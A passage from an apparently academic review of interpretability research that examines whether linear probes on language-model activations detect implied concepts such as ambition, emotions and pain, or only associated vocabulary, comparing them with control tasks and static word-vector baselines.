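The researchers compare the layer-0 probe to a bag-of-words model, which counts words and ignores their order. They argue that such averaging works only for contexts of a few sentences, citing evidence from 32-sentence stories in which only two sentences imply the concept. For the short passages, the 87% result means that static word vectors could still explain most of the probes' success. The same is true of probing results for many other concepts.

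*Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) also treats reliance on particular words as a weakness of ordinary probes. It gives the classifier only the changes in activations from one layer to the next, so whatever stays the same between the two layers cancels out. The paper reports that this reduces reliance on static word cues and outperforms conventional probing. Its tests cover commonsense reasoning, question answering and toxicity detection, and whether the gain would extend to an implied concept such as ambition is still unknown.

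### Small probes and random labels

A probe is trained, so a high score might reflect what the probe learned to compute rather than what the model had already computed. Abdelwahab and colleagues used two controls for this.

For ambition in Llama-3-8B, a probe reduced to 40 parameters still reached at least 75% accuracy at all three layers tested. The loss in accuracy from shrinking the probe varies a good deal by concept and layer. At layer 15, cutting the probe to 20 parameters lowers accuracy from 90% to 61% for investigation, but only from 91% to 74% for ambition. For democracy, the same cut loses 24 points at layer 15 but only 9 at layer 32, where accuracy is still 86%.

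These results make it unlikely that the probes succeed only because thousands of free weights can always fit some pattern, but they reveal less about what the pattern is. A small probe can detect research vocabulary as easily as a concept, because detecting the vocabulary takes only one suitable direction. Most of the small probes for ambition also score below the 87% that averaged starting vectors achieve, although the comparison is uneven because the layer-0 probe had all 4,096 parameters. Kunz and Kuhlmann had the same difficulty with grammar, where their most restricted probes often failed to beat word vectors that carried no context.

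For the second control, Abdelwahab and colleagues replaced either the activations or the labels with random ones. Accuracy fell to around 50% in every layer of every model. From this and the results for small probes, they conclude that the probes are not themselves learning the concepts.

The random controls support a narrower conclusion. If every passage gets a random label, even a probe that memorises the whole training set would score 50% on the test set, because nothing it learned applies to new passages. Chance accuracy on random labels therefore rules out some experimental mistakes, such as testing on the training passages. The control with random activations rules out success that needs no information from the text, for example because one label is more common than the other. Neither control can show whether a probe detects concepts or words, because both remove any link between the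 probe's input and the labels, whether that link comes from concepts or words.

The idea of a control task comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, and their version keeps that link. They studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe has to label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control, they drew one random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it every time that word appeared. "Dog" might get the tag for adverbs in every sentence. The tags say nothing about grammar, but a probe can still do well on new sentences if it recognises the words and remembers their tags. Hewitt and Liang then define selectivity:

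selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On an early language model called ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did almost equally well on real tags, but their scores on random tags show that the neural network could have scored nearly as well by memorising words, and that the linear probe could also have got much of its accuracy that way.

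Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers is also relevant to the rise in Llama's accuracies. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was 5.4 points lower. They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe takes advantage of this. Probes on two layers can thus have almost the same accuracy while depending on individual words to different extents.

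*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the method to part-of-speech tags in African languages. It again assigns each word a random tag, to distinguish grammatical knowledge from memorised pairings of words and tags, such as "walk" with "verb".

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is a poor imitation of language. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best possible solution is therefore a lookup table with no learned parameters, which returns the tag a word had in training and guesses the most common tag for words it has not seen.

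That objection matters less for concepts such as ambition, because the ability to look words up is what needs to be measured. A comparable control for short passages would assign each word a random positive or negative value and label each passage by whether its total is above zero. A probe could learn these labels only from which words occur. Its accuracy at each layer would show how much information about those words is available there, which random labels for whole passages cannot show.

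### Training and test passages from one generator

Abdelwahab and colleagues also acknowledge that test accuracy may be slightly misleading because one language model wrote every passage from the same prompts. If the model tends to express envy with "discontent" or ambition with start-ups, those patterns will appear in both the training and test passages. A probe that learned them would do well on the test passages but might fail on a novel or a private letter.

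They designed the templates to prevent such giveaways, but checked that the generator had followed them only by reading samples. They note that subtler patterns could still reveal the label. The printed samples show that the generator did not always follow the prompts, which prohibited referring to characters as "The" followed by a description. One ambition pair opens with "The founder of the startup" and "The visitor in the gallery". This slip affects the positive and the negative passage equally, so it doesn't reveal the label. A probe could use a slip that affected only one of them, even if the resulting statistical difference were slight.

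The researchers also warn that their results may not extend beyond these four concepts. They probed small models from 2024, so the results cannot establish how larger or newer models represent the same concepts.

### Yes/no labels and degree

Neither perfect accuracy nor a perfect AUC on these datasets could show that activations track how strongly a passage develops a concept, because yes/no labels do not rank one positive passage above another.

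The prompts also leave few differences in strength to detect, because they call for passages in which the concept is either obvious or irrelevant. Faint cases like Mara's late compliment should therefore be rare. The ban on showing even the opposite of the concept should also exclude passages like the one in which Mara feels no envy. The validation for ambition and envy has a similar gap, because the researchers dropped unclear examples before testing the classifier.

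Passages with the same label can still differ in how strongly they concern democracy. The passage about the woman who would let an online community decide gets the same label as one about a councilwoman whose district is steadfast in its civic engagement. Readers would probably call the second more strongly about democracy, and the probe may score it higher too. But without a measure of strength, nobody can tell whether a difference in scores reflects how much democracy is in the passage or how familiar its vocabulary is.

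Researchers could ask people to rate how strongly the concept features in each existing positive passage, then check whether the ratings rise with the probe's raw scores, before conversion to probabilities. The concept should feature strongly in most of these passages, so the test would cover only part of the scale, and a weak correlation would be hard to interpret. A better dataset would include passages where the concept is faint, moderate or central.

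It would also have to compare neighbouring levels separately, because some may be harder to tell apart than others. *Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations via Linear Probing* (2026) found this for concreteness, which comes in degrees. Probes separated fine differences most easily in the middle of the scale, less easily at the concrete end and least easily at the abstract end. If envy behaves similarly, a probe that reliably tells obvious envy from none could still do badly at telling slight envy from moderate envy.

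## Passages that convey a concept without naming it

Abdelwahab and colleagues removed explicit mentions mostly after the passages were written, by discarding those that contained certain word stems. Two lines of research on emotions instead prohibit naming the emotion from the start. In one, a language model wrote about 200,000 short stories under this rule, and the researchers used them to learn emotion directions. In the other, a clinical psychologist wrote a few hundred scenes to test whether probes detect emotion where a keyword search finds none.

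### Stories written under a word ban

Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write one-paragraph stories in which a character experiences a given emotion, without using the emotion's name or its synonyms. They requested 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotions, or 205,200 stories in total. The activations came from the same model, so the stories reflect what the model being studied associates with each emotion.

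To get from stories to directions, the researchers averaged each story's activations from the fiftieth token onwards and then averaged over the 1,200 stories for an emotion. With m₁ to m₁₇₁ as the resulting means, the direction for emotion e is:

vₑ = mₑ − (m₁ + … + m₁₇₁) / 171

Every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics, so subtracting the average across emotions removes whatever a topic adds regardless of emotion. Words that accompany one emotion across many topics still affect its direction. If frightened characters have racing hearts in stories about both job interviews and camping trips, racing hearts become part of the "afraid" direction. The subtraction also makes each direction contrast one emotion with the average of all 171, instead of with no emotion, so a joyful passage could score lower on the "afraid" direction than an unemotional one.

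The last step is the correction with emotionally neutral text. The researchers took enough of the main components of variation in that text's activations, u₁ to uₖ, to cover half of the variance and subtracted the part of vₑ that lies along each:

vₑ′ = vₑ − (vₑ · u₁)u₁ − … − (vₑ · uₖ)uₖ

This reduced some of the token-to-token fluctuation in scores, but the main findings held without it. It is unlikely to remove the influence of racing hearts, because neutral text is unlikely to mention them.

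Sofroniew and colleagues checked the stories by reading ten for each of thirty emotions. They did not report how many people read the stories or how many passed, and they did not release the collection. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, generated a new set of the same size with the same prompt and writer model, then repeated the check on 300 stories. Hollowell found that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion and that none of the 300 used its name or an obvious variant. This suggests a violation rate below about 1%, too low for the name to matter much in an average over 1,200 stories. But Hollowell was the only coder, and the check did not cover synonyms.

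In one of the two stories that failed the check, the situation implied exasperation but the character never showed it. That counts as an implied concept under the definition used here, so the stories that pass may lean towards visible expressions of emotion. Hollowell quotes a similar caution from Sofroniew and colleagues, that probes built from such stories may favour stereotypical or explicit expressions.

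### Twelve everyday scenarios

Sofroniew and colleagues then tried the directions on 12 messages to an assistant, each meant to evoke one emotion without naming it. In the message for "desperate", someone has been out of work for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice. In the one for "calm", someone sits with a cup of tea, watches the rain and asks for a book recommendation. The researchers took the activation at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the reply begins, and computed its cosine similarity with each direction. This is the projection described earlier divided by the length of the activation, so it lies between −1 and 1. Generally, the activation for each message was most similar to the direction for its own emotion.

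This is hard to explain if the directions respond only to the emotions' names, because the messages don't contain those names and, as far as anyone has checked, neither do the stories. Associated vocabulary could still explain it. The writer of the "angry" message wants to scream, the writer of the "guilty" one feels terrible, and the "loving" message mentions feeling grateful. With one message per emotion and no neutral versions, the test can't measure how much such phrases contribute.

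Measuring at the colon also makes the scores harder to interpret, because activations there predict activations during the reply. A high score for "sad" may reflect the user's loss, the sympathetic tone of the coming answer, or both. All 12 messages, including the angry and frightened ones, activated the "loving" direction, which Sofroniew and colleagues link to the assistant's tendency to reply with empathy. They then varied a single number within otherwise fixed messages, which is a better test of degree.

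Hollowell extracted the 171 directions from Gemma-2-27B, an open Google model not trained as an assistant, and applied them to 47,274 documents of ordinary text. Of the twenty top-scoring documents for each emotion, 3,420 in total, only 148 contained the emotion's name, and the name was the highest-scoring token in only nine of those. The directions therefore don't depend on their own labels, though a top document for "afraid" could still contain a synonym such as "scared".

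The locations of the peak scores are less encouraging. About half of the peaks fell on numerals, punctuation, blank space or function words, compared with two thirds for random directions. Peaks on punctuation aren't necessarily errors, because models may gather information about earlier text there. But 16 directions for kinds of fear shared most of their top passages, and their 320 peaks included only 72 distinct ones. Hollowell describes these directions as behaving like a single racing-heart detector. The word ban leaves in associated vocabulary, such as descriptions of a racing heart, which is why Barenholtz's test with static word vectors matters.

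### Scenes by a clinical psychologist

For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026), a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 vignettes that each convey an emotion without using any word for it. In one vignette about grief, a kitchen table is set for two, one plate is untouched, and a photograph and a small urn stand across from a woman's seat. The vignettes cover eight emotions: rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance. Each emotion has four vignettes in each of three topic domains. Those for grief involve a death, a ruined career or the end of a relationship, so that the vocabulary of death alone cannot identify them.

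The vignettes follow stricter rules than the stories. They exclude all emotion words, phrases expressing sentiment and descriptions of inner states, which would rule out "I feel terrible". Each vignette also has a neutral control from the same domain. For comparison, Keeman took 80 crowdsourced descriptions that cover the same eight emotions and contain emotion words.

He tested three open models, each in a base version and an "instruct" version trained further to follow instructions. The prompt gave two worked examples with emotion words, then a passage whose emotion the model had to name. Probes read the activation at the colon after "Answer". The worked examples do not seem to have supplied the signal, because results in the smallest instruct model were almost the same without them.

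The table gives AUROCs. The last two columns are for probes trained on one kind of passage and tested on telling emotions apart in the other.

| Model | Emotional or neutral, no emotion words | Layer where this levels off | Which emotion, with emotion words | Which emotion, no emotion words | Trained with words, tested without | Trained without words, tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 1.000 | 6 of 16 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.961 |
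| Llama-3.2-1B instruct | 1.000 | 4 of 16 | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 | 0.924 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 1.000 | 4 of 32 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 | 0.947 |
| Llama-3-8B instruct | 1.000 | 3 of 32 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| Gemma-2-9B base | 1.000 | 5 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 | 0.958 |
| Gemma-2-9B instruct | 1.000 | 4 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 | 0.956 |

Probes separated emotional from neutral passages with an AUROC of 1.0 in all six models, though Keeman in places gives 0.999 for Gemma-2-9B instruct. They were slightly worse at telling which emotion a vignette conveys. The chance level for these scores is 0.5. Keeman gives 12.5%, which is the accuracy of guessing among eight emotions.

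Keeman concludes that the models use separate mechanisms to detect emotional content and to identify the emotion. He finds that the first, which he calls affect reception, does not need keywords, while the second, emotion categorization, partly does. The scores alone do not establish this division, because a single mechanism could do worse at choosing among eight emotions, which is harder than telling emotional from neutral. The small drop without emotion words may also have other causes, since the crowdsourced descriptions come from many writers and have no control for topic, while one person wrote all the vignettes.

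The transfer scores are better evidence that the probes track more than emotion words. Probes trained on passages with emotion words scored between 0.81 and 0.94 on the vignettes, which a probe that had learned only those words could not classify. Probes trained on the vignettes and tested on passages with emotion words did better in every model. Keeman infers that vignettes without emotion words give a purer signal, but passages with emotion words may be easier to classify regardless of the training data.

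A probe might still learn the vignettes' topics rather than their emotions. If the training and test passages come from the same domains, it can identify grief by detecting bereavement. Keeman tested whether emotion mattered more than topic by comparing the activations for one emotion across domains with those for different emotions. None of the 48 tests was significant after correction for multiple testing, but with four vignettes per domain, they had only about a 20% to 40% chance of detecting effects of the size seen. Training a probe on two domains and testing it on the third would show more directly whether it relies on topic.

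### Copying activations between passages

Keeman also used activation patching, which copies an activation from one passage into the model's processing of another. He counted a patch as successful if the model's answer shifted towards the emotion of the source passage. In the three models for which he gives full results, 75% to 87.5% of patches between passages with emotion words succeeded, as did 45% to 62.5% of patches between vignettes. This is evidence that the activation affects the answer. But he copied it at the position just before the answer, and the most successful layers were often late ones, so the activation may hold little more than the answer the model is about to give.

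The most surprising result comes from patching activations from passages with emotion words into vignettes. When the passage and vignette conveyed the same emotion, seven of eight patches succeeded at the best layer. When they conveyed different emotions, all 17 did. Keeman concludes that the patch transfers a general signal that the text is emotional, and the model then identifies the vignette's own emotion. This doesn't follow from his definition of success, under which a patch from a rage passage succeeds if it shifts the answer for a grief vignette towards rage. Such a patch has transferred the particular emotion. His conclusion would make sense if he had counted answers that correctly named the vignette's emotion, and in places he describes the result that way. Patching in activations from neutral passages would help to decide between these interpretations, because those activations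 should not carry any emotional signal.

Keeman calls this proposed signal "affective salience", but it concerns whether a text is emotional at all. The patches did not vary how strongly a passage develops its emotion.

He also disabled attention in one layer at a time. In Llama-3.2-1B instruct, disabling it in layer 9 lowered accuracy by 52.5% for passages with emotion words and by 91.7% for vignettes. Accuracy on the vignettes fell by over 20% when attention was disabled in any one of 12 of the model's 16 layers, while only one layer had that effect on the other passages. The small model may have to combine more information when no emotion word is available, or its answers about vignettes may be easier to disrupt. The difference between the two kinds of passage largely disappeared in the 8- and 9-billion-parameter models.

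### Why detection might be easy

A perfect score by the third layer of 32 could mean that the model already represents that something terrible has happened, or that the emotional and neutral passages differ in simple ways.

Keeman's evidence against simple differences in wording begins with a keyword search. It used lists of 20 to 25 words for each of six emotions and about 35 each for positive and negative sentiment, and it found no emotion words in most vignettes. But a probe learns from labelled passages, so it could also pick up on words outside these lists, such as "urn" or "empty account", that usually appear in emotional passages. A comparable lexical baseline would be a word-based classifier trained on the same passages.

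The controls make this problem worse. Keeman describes the vignettes as rich in sensory detail and the neutral controls as comparatively flat and procedural. To test whether the probe was only detecting vivid writing, he wrote 24 more neutral passages of similar length and richness, about subjects such as watchmaking, tidal flats and canal locks. For Llama-3.2-1B instruct, the probe gave these passages an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the vignettes. The highest score among the new passages was 0.34, for a description of a salt flat.

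This largely rules out vividness as the explanation for that model. However, the new passages contain no human stakes, danger or conflict, so a probe that detects words for people in trouble would give the same results. A harder control would describe trouble without the feeling, such as an accountancy exercise about an invented case of an emptied savings account and a series of suspicious withdrawals.

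The average score of the 24 passages falls with depth, from 0.32 at layer 0 to below 0.17 by layer 7 and 0.04 at layer 10. Keeman attributes the layer 0 average to vocabulary and the decline to the model's use of context. But the colon after "Answer" has the same starting vector in every passage, so scores that vary between passages were probably measured after at least one layer of processing. The decline could also mean only that the model gathers traces of the words at the final token, which is also a possible explanation for the results of Abdelwahab and colleagues' last-token probes.

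In *From Syntax to Emotion*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) used sparse autoencoders to follow features through the layers and found that emotion-related ones emerge only in the last of three phases. This is compatible with the probes' perfect early detection, because a probe can combine many weak clues to emotion before any single feature represents it. The early detection is thus good evidence that the probes don't need emotion words, but weak evidence that the models understand the scenes.

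### A larger set with two levels of intensity

*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) extends the collection to 480 items. It has 192 vignettes at peak intensity, four for each combination of eight emotions and six domains, and 192 neutral controls. Another 48 vignettes convey the same emotions at moderate intensity, and 48 vivid passages without emotion extend the check for descriptive richness.

Each control now keeps the characters, objects, setting and approximate length of its vignette. In one rage vignette, a father finds his daughter's college fund empty after his brother signed six withdrawals, each just under the reporting threshold. In the control, the fund has grown by 4% and the brother has co-signed an account with six automatic deposits. The father picks up his phone in both. This control is a far closer match than a flat procedural text, but it replaces "zero" and "withdrawal" with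 "grown" and "deposits". So although Keeman is right that a probe can't separate such pairs by emotion words, it may still separate them by words for loss and gain.

He checked the set with three existing tools. VADER scores a text's sentiment using a list of words and simple rules. The NRC Emotion Lexicon links about 14,000 words to emotions. The third tool is a neural classifier that reads words in context and has seven output classes. None of the strongly positive or negative words VADER found named an emotion. The most frequent included "hand", "block", "death" and "approved".

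VADER nevertheless gave the vignettes more negative scores than the controls. Dividing the reported test statistics by the 36,864 possible pairs of a vignette and a control converts them to AUCs. VADER ranked the vignette as more negative in 69% of pairs, and the neural classifier ranked it as more emotional in 73%. A word list not fitted to these passages therefore does almost as well as a classifier that uses context. A word-based classifier trained on the passages themselves might do much better, which makes the earlier perfect detection scores look less remarkable.

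Neither word list could identify which emotion a vignette conveys. VADER rated rage and grief as slightly positive and amazement as negative. The neural classifier mostly chose disgust and was right for only 5.2% of vignettes, compared with 82.5% of passages with emotion words. Part of this gap may arise because its seven classes do not match the eight emotions one to one. Keeman takes the result as further evidence that detecting the presence of emotion is easier than identifying which emotion it is. But Keeman wrote and judged the vignettes himself, and no independent readers have confirmed which emotion each one conveys, or that it conveys one at all.

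He also warns that vignettes for loathing sometimes use dehumanising language, such as calling a child a "scheduling problem", which models may associate with disgust. He adds that scenes of admiration or amazement may simply be more interesting than their controls.

The set's intensity levels are its most useful addition for studying degree. A peak rage vignette involves an immediate betrayal with irreversible consequences, while a moderate one involves irritation that builds up over a workday. Peak vignettes should score higher than moderate ones if activations track how strongly a passage develops an emotion, and about the same if activations track only which emotion is present.

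Keeman explicitly leaves these predictions untested in *AIPsy-Affect*, and the May 2026 list of findings from his lab, Keido Labs, includes no result on intensity. The only evidence of a gradient comes from the neural classifier, whose average probability that a text is emotional was 0.44 for peak vignettes, 0.29 for moderate ones and 0.24 for neutral controls. These scores come from a separate classifier and estimate how likely a text is to be emotional, which can differ from how strong the emotion is.

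The same ambiguity would affect a test on activations. Keeman made the moderate vignettes milder by lowering the severity of events, but also by placing them further away in time or making them ambiguous. A lower probe score on an ambiguous vignette may therefore reflect uncertainty about whether anyone is angry, rather than milder anger. The comparison is also small, because moderate vignettes cover only three domains. Each emotion has six moderate vignettes and 12 peak ones, and the moderate ones have no neutral controls. The levels would be much more useful if several readers gave each vignette separate ratings for how clear and how strong the emotion is.

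### Measuring how implicit a sentence is

Some passages leave more to the reader than others, but a word ban only separates passages that use the banned words from those that don't. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *IMPSCORE*, trained a model to measure implicitness on a scale. They define it as the gap between a sentence's literal meaning and what its speaker means by it. The gap is large if someone says "I'm finding it a bit hard to concentrate" to mean "You are talking too loudly", and almost zero if they make the complaint directly.

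ImpScore first turns a sentence into a vector with an existing language model. It then uses learned matrices to extract one shorter vector for the literal meaning, s, and another for the intended meaning, p, in the same space. The score is one minus their cosine similarity:

I = 1 − cos(s, p)

It ranges from 0, when the two vectors point the same way, to 2, when they point in opposite directions. Nobody labelled the two meanings separately. ImpScore learned the matrices from 56,290 pairs of an implicit sentence and an explicit one with a similar meaning. During training, a pair incurred a penalty unless the implicit sentence scored at least 0.5 higher:

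penalty = max(0, 0.5 − (I_implicit − I_explicit))

ImpScore gave the implicit sentence the higher score in 95% of held-out pairs. Wang and colleagues also had ImpScore and five participants rank sets of four sentences from most explicit to most implicit, on topics such as asking a roommate to move out. ImpScore agreed with the reference order on about 5.3 of the six pairs per set, within the participants' range. It always scored the most explicit sentence below the most implicit one, so its errors involved smaller differences.

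*One Sentence, Two Embeddings* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) independently tested ImpScore on a different dataset and found an accuracy of 81%. On the data from Wang and colleagues, always choosing the longer sentence as the implicit one was right 73% of the time, because implicit sentences there tend to be longer. Some of ImpScore's success may therefore come from length, so it is best used to compare passages of matched length.

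Scoring the implied passages with ImpScore could show whether they differ in how much they leave unsaid, and whether probes do worse on the more implicit ones. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo and two other systems generally missed more hate speech as its implicitness rose. But the score is not tied to any concept, so a sentence about envy can score as highly implicit because it also hints at a divorce. The score also does not measure salience. Mara's hope that the roof will leak and her late compliment both leave her envy unsaid, though it is stronger in one than in the other.

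ImpScore's second output estimates how far apart the intended meanings of two sentences are. This comes closer to checking for a particular concept, because one could compare a vignette with a plain statement such as "Mara envied her sister". In the user study, it picked the sentence closest in meaning to a reference in nine of ten three-option questions. However, ImpScore was trained on short texts, so this use would need testing on whole vignettes.

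The score could also reflect another difference between Keeman's vignettes and their controls. The vignettes imply more than they state, while a passage about a growing college fund mostly doesn't. A probe could therefore separate the two by detecting that something is implied, without detecting emotion. Passages that imply something unemotional would control for this, such as one in which a shopkeeper turns the sign on the door to let a customer know that it is closing time.

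## How much word association alone explains

A story written under a ban on the word "desperate" can still describe the situations that the word usually accompanies. In a sample story for that emotion from Sofroniew and colleagues, a man faces arrest and has no job, and his wife has left him. Barenholtz points out that the story avoids "desperate" but contains many of the words found near it in ordinary text.

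To find out how much such vocabulary explains, he represents each passage with static word vectors instead of the language model's activations. He then builds the same kind of direction that the original researchers built from activations and compares the scores.

### An average of fixed vectors

Word2Vec, GloVe and fastText are methods from the 2010s that use a large body of text to give each word in a vocabulary a vector of a few hundred numbers. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Barenholtz used ready-made sets of vectors with 300 numbers per word, one of them based on about 100 billion words of news, and represented each passage by the average of its words' vectors.

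The average does not depend on word order, so "Mara envied her sister" and "Her sister envied Mara" get the same vector. Each word's vector also stays the same across contexts. As Barenholtz notes, "sharp" has one vector, whether the text is about a sharp pain or a sharp suit.

When two sentences are closely matched in wording, only a few words can make their averages differ. The sentences about the leaking roof and the insurer each have 22 words and share 17 of them, so any difference in their envy scores has to come from "hoped", "that", "roof", "would" and "leak" in one and "sent", "total", "to", "insurer" and a second "the" in the other. If a direction built on these averages still separates many such pairs, the words that differ are enough to tell the sentences apart.

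The calculation is the same as for the layer-0 probe that reached 87% for ambition, except that the vectors come from outside the language model. Because averaging discards so much information, Barenholtz treats his results as a lower bound on what word associations can support.

### Twelve emotions in stories that avoid naming them

Sofroniew and colleagues did not release their emotion stories, so Barenholtz used a smaller set that another researcher, Foluso Ogunlana, had generated with the same prompt using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. The set covers 12 emotions and 100 topics, and 709 stories remained after filtering. Barenholtz built the directions from stories on 75 topics and tested them on 188 stories about the other 25, so a direction's success could not come from topics shared between the training and test stories.

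He built two directions for each emotion. The story direction follows the original method but uses averaged word vectors instead of activations. The label direction is the static vector for the emotion's name minus the average vector for the other eleven names, and it uses no stories.

| Word vectors | Story direction, AUC | Story direction, right emotion of twelve | Label direction, AUC | Label direction, right emotion of twelve |
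|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.84 | 41.5% | 0.75 | 27.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.87 | 48.4% | 0.78 | 33.0% |
| fastText | 0.88 | 51.1% | 0.80 | 31.4% |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 8.3% | 0.50 | 8.3% |

The label directions show most clearly why banning a word from a story is not enough to rule out word association. A word's static vector summarises the words it usually appears with. If a story about fear leaves out "afraid" but includes words that often appear near it, the average of the story's word vectors still lies towards "afraid". Barenholtz writes that the label directions reproduce most of the result. That is true of AUC, where they achieve between three quarters and four fifths of the story directions' improvement over guessing, but they achieve a little over half when the task is to choose among twelve emotions.

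These figures may not apply to the original stories. Ogunlana's filter discarded 493 of 1,300 generated texts, almost all because they named an emotion, whereas Hollowell found none that did so among 300 stories by Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that names emotions so often may also use more stock phrases in the stories that pass the filter, which would make the emotion unusually easy to identify from vocabulary. On the other hand, Barenholtz built his directions from only about 520 stories, and more might have improved them.

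A larger gap is that he reports no language model's score on these 709 stories. His results show that vocabulary identifies the emotion fairly well, but not how much a model would improve on that. Hollowell's reconstruction of the original collection would allow a direct comparison of static vectors and activations on the same held-out topics. Hollowell cautions that directions from this collection describe emotion as Claude depicts it in fiction, so the comparison would still be limited to Claude's style.

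### Comments that people wrote

Banning words like "afraid" could also make the stories unusual, because writers may compensate by mentioning trembling hands more often. Barenholtz therefore repeated the test on GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that annotators labelled with 27 emotions. He built the directions from about 43,000 comments and tested them on about 5,400 others.

The mean AUC was 0.79 to 0.82, depending on the word vectors. About a quarter of the comments contained at least one word from a list of 244, made up of the names of the 27 emotions, their synonyms and related forms. Removing those comments lowered the AUC by only about 0.01, to between 0.78 and 0.81.

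So emotion words contribute little to the score even when writers were free to use them. Many of the remaining comments may still express an emotion openly, since someone can swear at a stranger without using a word for anger. The test supports the claim that associated vocabulary is enough to recognise many emotions, but it provides little evidence about passages where readers must infer an emotion from events.

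### Sentences about pain

Unlike the emotion comparison, the pain comparison uses the same sentences to test language models and static vectors. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) looked for a pain direction in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Its main set has 200 short first-person texts that end with "I feel:". Half describe something painful, such as a knife slicing into a finger, a bereavement or a humiliation. The other half describe fear, other negative emotions, bad events, harmless bodily sensations or neutral facts. A second set covers the same categories with a fixed template in which only one or two key words change.

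Barenholtz built the pain direction from static vectors in the same way and tested it on sentences he had not used to build it. He compared the results with those from keywords and other surface features of the wording, which an independent review of the pain study had tried. The table gives the AUCs.

| Method | Pain or control, natural wording | Pain or control, template | Pain or intense positive experience | Pain or everyday statement |
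|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best surface features | 0.73 | 0.67 | not tested | not tested |
| GloVe | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Word2Vec | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| fastText | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 25 language models | 0.91–1.00 | 0.85–0.94 | separated in every model | separated in every model |

The reviewers had concluded from the low keyword scores that the separation was not lexical. Static vectors undermine that conclusion by closing about half the gap between keywords and the models, though the remaining gap is considerable. The median language model scored 0.98 on natural wording, so it misranked about 2 in every 100 pairs of a pain sentence and a control. Static vectors misranked 12 to 15, and the surface features misranked 27. However, Tagliabue and colleagues could choose the best layer of each model, while static vectors offer only one version of each sentence.

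The gap between static word vectors and the models looks clearest when pain sentences are compared with sentences about intense positive experiences. Tagliabue and colleagues did not use the positive sentences to build the pain direction, and the two sets may share vocabulary for strong sensation. They report that the models separated the two sets in every case, while static vectors barely did. The size of the gap is unclear because they don't give the models' AUCs for this comparison.

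Barenholtz also re-examined the evidence that the direction encodes pain rather than distress in general. In the language models, the pain direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a fear direction, but this method subtracts controls that include fear sentences, which removes much of what pain and fear have in common. When Tagliabue and colleagues built both directions against neutral sentences instead, the similarity rose to 0.58. Static vectors gave almost the same pattern, with similarities of −0.01 to 0.05 under the first method and 0.54 to 0.61 under the second. The low similarity therefore came largely from the method, and the remaining partial difference between pain and fear is already present in the vocabulary.

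### What static vectors fail to reproduce

Tagliabue and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper by running the static-vector test themselves. They got nearly the same AUCs, 0.84 to 0.88 for natural wording. They argue that word meanings alone are enough to separate the two sets of sentences, and that a word-association explanation should also reproduce the pain direction's other properties.

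One such property is agreement between the two sets of sentences. The direction from natural wording and the one from the template had a cosine similarity of 0.61 in the language models and between 0.14 and 0.30 with static vectors. One would expect this if the models represent something that both sets share, while the static vectors follow the particular words in each. But the similarities also depend on how the directions are built. In the models, the similarity rises to 0.92 when both directions are built against neutral sentences, so the comparison would be more convincing if static vectors were tested that way too.

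The models' activations scored about one standard deviation higher on the pain direction when a user mistreated the model than when a user described their own suffering. With static vectors, the difference ranged from −0.44 to 0.30. Both kinds of conversation use words such as "grief" and "abuse", and averaging the vectors for those words doesn't capture who was harmed.

The experiment by Tagliabue and colleagues supports the conclusion that averages of fixed word vectors cannot account for these properties. It does not support their broader conclusion that statistical correlations between words cannot explain them. A stronger baseline that learned associations between short phrases, for example, could tell "you are worthless" from "I am worthless" without representing pain.

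### What the models' advantage may consist of

Language models did better than static vectors on pain, which could be because they represent pain or because they use word associations better. Barenholtz has more detailed evidence on this question, but it concerns the locations of places rather than pain.

A linear probe on Llama-2-7B predicted latitude and longitude from a place's name with an R² of about 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average location. Averaged word vectors reached only 0.50 to 0.59. Barenholtz then used static vectors with one entry per Wikipedia article instead of one per word, so that different places named Springfield had separate vectors. For places with an entry, these vectors reached 0.79, compared with 0.89 to 0.90 for Llama-2-7B. Giving each place its own fixed vector therefore removed much of the model's apparent advantage.

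Something similar could happen with pain or envy. A model may use the surrounding words to work out that "sharp" describes a pain and not a suit, then rely on the associations of that sense. Averaging word vectors would not be enough for this, but the model would not need to represent who feels what. The parallel is only suggestive, because a place has a fixed location that an article's vector can record, while whether Mara is envious depends on the passage.

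Barenholtz also divided the activations into a part that static vectors can predict and a remainder:

A = SB + R

The remainder R is what is left of the activations A after subtracting the part that a linear map B, fitted on training items, predicts from the static vectors S for the same items. A new probe on R reached an R² of only 0.27 to 0.39 in Llama-2-7B, even though the subtraction removed a third or less of the activations' variance. Removing the same amount of variance along random directions made almost no difference.

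The same method would suit implied concepts such as envy. If a probe could still find envy in R, the activations would contain information about it that no linear map from averaged word vectors supplies. A failure would be harder to interpret because envy and its vocabulary usually occur together, so subtracting what they share would also remove much of any genuine representation of envy.

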